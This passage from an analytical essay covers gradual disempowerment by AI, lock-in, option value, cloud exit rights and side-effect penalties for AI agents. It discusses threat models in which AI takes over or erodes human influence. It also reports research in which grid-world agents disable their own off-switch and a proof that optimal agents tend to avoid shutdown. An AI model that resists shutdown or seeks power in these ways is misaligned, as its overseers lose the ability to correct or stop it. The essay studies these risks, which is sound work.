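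This resembles the effects of optimisation described earlier much more closely than the AGI-enforced constitution does. Company accounts don't record the public's influence over the economy, so that influence is like the attributes missing from the machine's objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. People have had that influence because companies needed them for things the accounts do record. If a machine supplies those things more cheaply, a company can replace its workers without losing anything it measures, while a rival that keeps its workers pays more. Defence ministries face similar pressure from other countries. The hospitals lost their paper procedure in much the same way.

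The change could start before AI is good enough to do the work. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and firms have less reason to train them. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a simplified model in which wages rise as AI spreads, then collapse before it can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that people were keeping their influence.

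Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a healthy part of society tries to correct an unhealthy one, it can move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer relies on their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby the government for weaker rules.

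Kulveit and colleagues call the likely result "effectively irreversible", because people would have lost the money, votes and bargaining power that they might have used to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how people would gradually lose influence, but say much less about why no later generation could regain it. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as a question for research.

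### Would anything last that long?

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into one lasting state even though it has been in constant flux. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. He thinks change has continued largely because rulers died, could not fully shape their successors, and faced surprises and rivals, and that advanced technology might remove all of these causes. The analogy shows only that flux can end, so his argument depends on whether he is right about the technology.

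He uses historical purges to argue that powerful people will try to entrench themselves once they can. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Pol Pot tried to purify Cambodia in the 1970s, but a Vietnamese invasion drove him from power in 1979. These cases are good evidence that powerful people want to entrench themselves, but mixed evidence that they can. They also show that success depends heavily on whether there are outsiders able to intervene.

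Rivals might always find a way to overcome a society's defences. Castles and trenches worked only until someone invented a better attack, and MacAskill accepts that every period of strong defence so far has been temporary. He suggests that the pattern could stop once there was nothing important left to invent, but nobody knows when that would be, or whether defence would then have the advantage. Even a victorious civilisation might eventually meet another from a different planet, and Assadi credits Finnveden with the observation that the problem of competition would then start again.

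Errors are less certain to bring change. March's model predicts ignorance where everyone agrees, but an AGI institution could avoid this by observing the world directly and learning new facts while keeping its goal fixed. Every copy would share a badly written goal, however, so none would have a reason to correct it. That mistake might make life worse for everyone without weakening the institution.

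A broader objection is that effects *wash out*, meaning that later events eventually swamp the consequences of anything people do now. Those who believe this often make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill answers that extinction is less exceptional than it looks. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If that failed, he sees about an even chance that aliens would one day settle our part of space. If both chances were exactly 50 percent, preventing human extinction would change whether a civilisation exists in our part of space in only a quarter of cases, and in the rest it would change which civilisation that is.

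An AI that seized power would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that some differences between civilisations last. This is an effective reply to people who worry about AI takeover but dismiss every other long-run effect, though not to people who doubt all such effects. The argument therefore still depends on whether the mechanisms would work.

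Some people who take lock-in seriously have admitted that little supports it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named this as a weak point of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Would people let it happen?

The gradual account has a different problem, since it seems to require people to accept their own decline. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual account leaves out the social mechanisms by which people interpret a technology, organise and fight over it. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the farm labourers who destroyed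 threshing machines in the 1830s, and to recent strikes by American screenwriters over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the Luddites did.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, China's ruling party controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Given these differences, a single worldwide slide seems unlikely. A forecast of AI dominance could also defeat itself if it frightened enough people into stopping AI first. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in which the expectation of advanced AI changes society before the technology arrives.

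The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including the possibility that states will use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and they propose remedies such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But they do not work out who would fight whom, or when. Jedlička does not fully work this out either, and says his framework is not a complete predictive model.

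His examples are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance succeeds. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolution. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, the timing of resistance matters a great deal. A strike by screenwriters has force while studios need people to write scripts, but the same strike might achieve nothing ten years later.

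Differences between countries could preserve alternatives, much as ordinary corn survived in seed companies' fields while almost everyone planted the vulnerable kind. A country that kept people in its courts, factories and army could show others how to bring people back. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI will fall behind those that don't, leaving the most powerful economies in the places where people have the least influence. The cautious countries would then serve as a reserve only if they could defend themselves or persuade others to join them, so Assadi's conditions apply here too.

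### From cloud contracts to permanence

Several things would have to change before the difficulty of leaving a cloud provider today could lead to a constitution that lasts a million years.

| Dependence today | What permanence would require |
|---|---|
| A customer cannot afford to change supplier | No government or later generation could pay for the change either |
| Staff lose a skill through using AI | Nobody anywhere keeps the skill or can relearn it |
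| A few firms own the chips and data centres | The owners can defeat every authority that might overrule them |
| Employers need fewer people | People lose their income, political power and ability to resist together, in every country |

Researchers have proposed parts of this connection. One expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues worried that AI lets companies "remain competitive for longer". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that a society that replaces labour with AI may become less able to train people, maintain complex systems and govern the infrastructure it depends on. Both effects could last for decades, but neither source explains why they would be impossible to reverse.

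*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests a link between individual habits and the gradual loss of human influence. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams cost less but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it. This is a conjecture, separate from the study's observations of present use.

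*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which the economy, politics and culture decline together. Attempts to use one to repair another fail because all three have become equally short-sighted. If this happened, the decline would be permanent, but a scenario cannot establish that it will happen.

Nobody appears to have shown that today's dependence leads to permanent lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes in its own account of gradual delegation that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment. Regulators' achievements so far also count against permanence. The CMA got Microsoft and AWS to drop their fees for customers who leave, and the firms would have had little reason to agree if governments had no power over them. MacAskill's escape velocity could in principle turn a firm's few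 years of market power into something much longer, but the firm would have to gain power over its regulators along the way.

Concentrated infrastructure could still help someone trying to make their power permanent. It is easier to stop people from building a disloyal AI if all advanced chips come from a few factories than if hundreds of companies can make them. But opponents can also shut down a few factories more easily, at least while they still need people to run them.

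## How can alternatives be kept open, and when is it worth the cost?

Suppose the city council has not yet signed the contract for its AI scheduler. The city will gain $100 million if the system suits the hospitals and lose $60 million if it does not. Both outcomes are equally likely, so signing now is worth $20 million on average, compared with nothing for turning the system down.

The council could also wait a year to see how the system works in another city. Waiting would cost $10 million in longer queues, but the council would then know which outcome to expect. It would sign only if the system had worked well there, so waiting is worth $40 million on average (half of $100 million, less the $10 million).

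*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed the idea for irreversible decisions about nature. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

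*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the calculation as the average value of the best choice in each possible case, minus the value of the single choice that looks best on average. For the council this is (100 + 0)/2 − 20, or $30 million, which is the most it should pay to wait. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn.

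### An exit instead of a delay

If the contract lets the city leave, a bad choice would cost it only $15 million, including the move back.

| What the council does | System suits the hospitals | System does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs now with no exit | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Waits a year | 90 | −10 | 40 |
| Signs now with an exit | 100 | −15 | 42.5 |

With an exit option, signing now becomes the best choice. Making a choice reversible can therefore be worth more than delaying it, because the hospitals benefit at once if the system is good. Signing with an exit option is better than waiting as long as a bad choice costs less than $20 million in total.

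The exit clause also has to work in practice. If there is a one-in-five chance that the city tries to leave and cannot, and so loses the full $60 million, signing now is worth $38 million and waiting is again the better choice. The two options are worth the same when the chance of failure is one in nine. A council that relies on an exit clause should therefore test it, for example by exporting a month of records and loading them into another system.

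Delaying a decision is useful only if decision-makers learn something by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Delay can also do harm. A government that postpones action on global warming avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet keeps warming. Anyone who cites option value as a reason to delay regulating AI, or building it, has to account for what changes during the delay.

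There is little evidence on how large option value usually is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that Canadian copper mines timed their investments much as the theory predicts, so at least some firms seem to take option value into account when their own money is at stake.

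### Deciding before the harms are known

Some effects of a technology appear only when people use it widely. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the resulting dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

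Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes would be cheap to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He also identified four features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A planner can check for these without knowing what will go wrong. Gas plants and chip factories have all four, while a downloaded AI model that runs on ordinary rented servers has few of them.

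The council could follow this advice by trying the scheduler in three of its twelve hospitals. Suppose the council could learn nothing from another city because the two cities' hospitals are too different. Waiting is then worth only $10 million, since the council pays for the delay and still has to guess. A trial in a quarter of the hospitals would risk a quarter of the loss, or $15 million, and delaying the other nine would cost $7.5 million. If the trial shows whether the scheduler suits the city, the trial is worth (100 − 15)/2 − 7.5, or $35 million. However, a trial in three hospitals might miss a problem that appears only when all twelve depend on the scheduler.

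Small units may also cost more to run, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility can mean giving up economies of scale. He warned that planners tend to underestimate the value of flexibility. In what he called the *hedging circle*, energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the forecast. Utilities that build gas plants for AI data centres could repeat this pattern.

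Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could influence powerful organisations. This gap is serious because the people who would need a way out often don't negotiate the contract. The hospital clerks, for example, had no say when the council chose its vendor.

### The legal right to leave

The European Union's Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. A provider cannot require more than two months' notice before the switch begins. The switch should then take no more than 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, the provider may not charge for it. Providers of basic computing services must help the customer get equivalent results from the new service, and other providers must offer open interfaces. Providers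 do not have to reveal trade secrets or develop new technology to make a switch possible.

Customers can still face early termination fees, according to TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*. Ending switching charges also does not remove the technical barriers that the CMA found in the UK. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that early reforms have had little effect and that lawmakers should tackle how large providers bundle their products.

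The law also limits data transfer charges more strictly for customers who leave a cloud provider than for those who stay and keep a backup elsewhere. A hospital that moves to another cloud will pay nothing to transfer its data. If it stays and copies its records to a second cloud every night, its provider can still charge the actual cost of the transfers, as Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* explains. The charge may be small, but it falls on the customers who do most to protect themselves.

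Customers with existing contracts may get weaker protection. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to exempt custom-made services and smaller providers' services from most of the rules on switching providers if the customer signed by 12 September 2025. The ban on switching charges would still apply. Two committees of the European Parliament have drafted amendments to delete the exemptions, partly because a provider could relabel an ordinary service as custom-made. The exemptions would spare small firms the cost of renegotiating old contracts, but customers signed those contracts before they had a right to leave.

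It is too early to know whether the Act will make customers switch more often, but the effect of an older rule is somewhat encouraging. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone company, and the economist Brian Viard later found that prices fell as a result. However, a telephone number is much easier to move than a hospital's records.

The Data Act may do more by changing what buyers ask for before they sign. *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (NORDIA Law, 2026) reports that public bodies in Nordic countries increasingly want a credible exit plan, even in Norway, where the Act does not yet apply. NORDIA Law sells advice on the subject and gives no figures. It also notes that Norway's government wants more joint purchasing, which makes dependence on any one provider more costly. *Cloud providers lose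 switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator has drafted a 28-question checklist for cloud contracts. A council could use something similar before signing, while it still has other bidders.

### Watching the suppliers that banks share

Financial regulators have taken a different approach, partly because they do not expect banks to leave the large cloud providers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must have exit plans for the technology suppliers behind their critical functions. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 suppliers as critical to the whole financial system, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these firms, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks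 to stop using a supplier.

That last power depends on banks having workable exit plans. If a bank could not run its payments without AWS, ordering it to leave would hurt the bank's customers before it hurt AWS. Oversight may make a shared supplier more reliable without creating an alternative to it. It could also increase concentration if banks came to regard the 19 firms as officially approved. No study appears to have measured whether the regime has reduced outages or dependence.

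### Second suppliers, stored seeds and practised skills

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, Boeing for up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX for up to $2.6 billion. Ten years later Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first flight with a crew. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX craft in March 2025. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it would probably have had to ask Russia for seats. People remember this case because the second supplier proved necessary, so we can't judge from it how often paying for one is worthwhile.

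Stored seeds have also proved useful. The Svalbard vault, on an Arctic island, holds duplicate seeds from seed banks around the world. When civil war cut researchers off from a seed bank near Aleppo in Syria, they withdrew about 38,000 samples from Svalbard in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh duplicates back. Like the seed companies after the corn blight, they could rebuild from a small stock.

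Skills need more upkeep than seeds. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. But practising the wrong part of a skill may not help much. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A hospital drill should likewise make clerks decide which operation to postpone, as well as fill in the paper forms.

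Organisations that never rehearse may still manage if they are lucky. In March 2019 an attack disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. Some plants kept working by hand, helped by paper records and retired staff who remembered the old methods. Ten years later, fewer of those staff would have been available. Even with this help, the attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

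Organisations that assess each danger separately can also underestimate how often they would need a reserve, and so cut one that is worth keeping. Suppose rehearsing the paper procedure costs the city $200,000 a year and would save $9 million in a long computer failure. The rehearsals pay for themselves if such a failure happens more than once in 45 years. If the council considers only cyberattacks and expects one every 60 years, it will cancel the rehearsals. But the procedure would also help if the vendor went bankrupt or its cloud provider failed. If each of these is as likely as a cyberattack, the city would need the procedure about once in 20 years, and the rehearsals would save more than twice their cost.

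### AI systems that preserve options

Developers could also make an AI system count lost options as a cost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, proposed a penalty based on how easily an agent can still reach other states of the world. A state has a reachability of 1 if the agent is already there, less if it is many steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The score for an action is then

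task reward − weight × average loss of reachability

The average covers all states. The loss for each state is how much harder it is to reach than if the agent had done nothing. A state that becomes easier to reach counts as zero, so gains cannot cancel losses.

Suppose a scheduling system could reach five arrangements of the hospitals, and closing the paper office would make two of them impossible. If each of those two had a reachability of 0.73, the average loss across all five would be (0.73 + 0.73)/5, or about 0.29. With a penalty of 10 times this loss, the system would close the office only if doing so improved its task score by more than about 2.9.

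The penalty depends heavily on what the agent's actions are compared with. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small simulated grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent crosses the room on another errand. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. When the penalty compared the world with one where the agent had never acted, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

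*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could achieve that goal after an action and after doing nothing. The score is

task reward − weight × total change in ability to achieve the extra goals

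Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains as well as losses. If an action raises the agent's ability to achieve one goal by 2 and lowers its ability to achieve another by 3, the total change is 5. Counting gains matters when an agent can disable its own off-switch, because doing so closes none of its options and preserves many. In grid tests, an agent with this penalty left the switch alone, while one with relative reachability disabled it. The agent with Turner and colleagues' penalty also avoided the unwanted side effects in the other four tests.

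*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in much larger simulated worlds full of patterns that grow and change. An agent that preserved its ability to achieve just one random goal avoided many side effects while doing its task, though somewhat less efficiently. These worlds are still far simpler than a hospital, where nobody can list every possible state. The clerk's skill would also fade over years without practice, so a system that measured only the immediate effects of its actions would miss the loss.

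It also matters whose options the system protects. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, an agent can achieve most goals better if it keeps its own options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. An AI system that valued its own future choices could therefore reduce ours.

More recent work tries to protect the user's options instead. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a user study, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 percent of the time. This is encouraging evidence that such a tool can be pleasant to use. But the study measured choices within a short programming task, and a city using such an assistant could still depend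 completely on the company that runs it.

### When people should close a path

There is a strong case for closing some paths, partly because keeping them open costs money. A hospital that pays for a second supplier has less to spend on surgeons. Variety also spreads expertise thinly. A regulator with $10 million to test hospital scheduling systems could spend it all on one, or $1 million on each of ten. Ten lightly tested systems may fail at different times, but patients could be safer with one that the regulator understands well.

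Closing one path can also open others. A common track gauge prevents railways from choosing their own, but it lets them buy wagons from any manufacturer and run trains across borders. Similarly, the Data Act's requirement for open interfaces limits how providers can design their systems but gives their customers more suppliers to choose from.

Some people's options endanger everyone else's. Suppose ten laboratories each keep the ability to make an organism that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of releasing it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is about 9.6 percent per decade. A ban would remove an option from ten laboratories, but it would protect far more options for the rest of the world. Arguments for variety depend on the assumption that one experimenter's failure leaves the others free to continue, which is untrue here.

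Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments closed off a dangerous path by phasing out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The ban would probably have worked less well if companies had expected governments to drop it, because they would have had less reason to invest in substitutes.

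An agreement between rival countries may give both time to think if it is hard to leave. If two countries agree to limit the development of dangerous AI but either can leave within a week, each has to keep preparing for the other's departure. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes this incentive to break an agreement and race ahead. He is more hopeful about agreements where each side would soon notice cheating and could respond.

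Slowing AI down could centralise power. MacAskill suggests that a country or coalition with a large lead would be able to pause at a critical moment, but he recognises that such a lead might produce a single, extremely powerful entity. He therefore prefers plans that divide power among companies or allied democracies. Power would have to stay divided throughout the pause, when the leaders would have the best opportunity to end the division.

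People can close a path without destroying the means of reopening it. Chemists still know how to make the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts, and governments could change the treaty if they had a good reason. Smallpox is a harder case because researchers may need samples of the virus to develop treatments, but the virus could also escape. The United States and Russia still hold samples, and the World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed a decision on destroying them. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA they had ordered by mail. If scientists could rebuild smallpox the same way, the samples would be less valuable as a reserve, but destroying them would also remove less of the danger.

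MacAskill proposes commitments with an end date for questions that people expect to understand better later. Major new laws and institutions, such as those on rights for AI systems, might expire after 20 years unless legislators renewed them. He points to Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations over permanent terms started five years later, and those terms took effect after another four years.

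An end date is less suitable for a ban on something dangerous, because a company that expects the ban to lapse may keep preparing for that day. An end date also leaves little choice if the alternatives have disappeared by then, as they had for the city when its vendor doubled the price.
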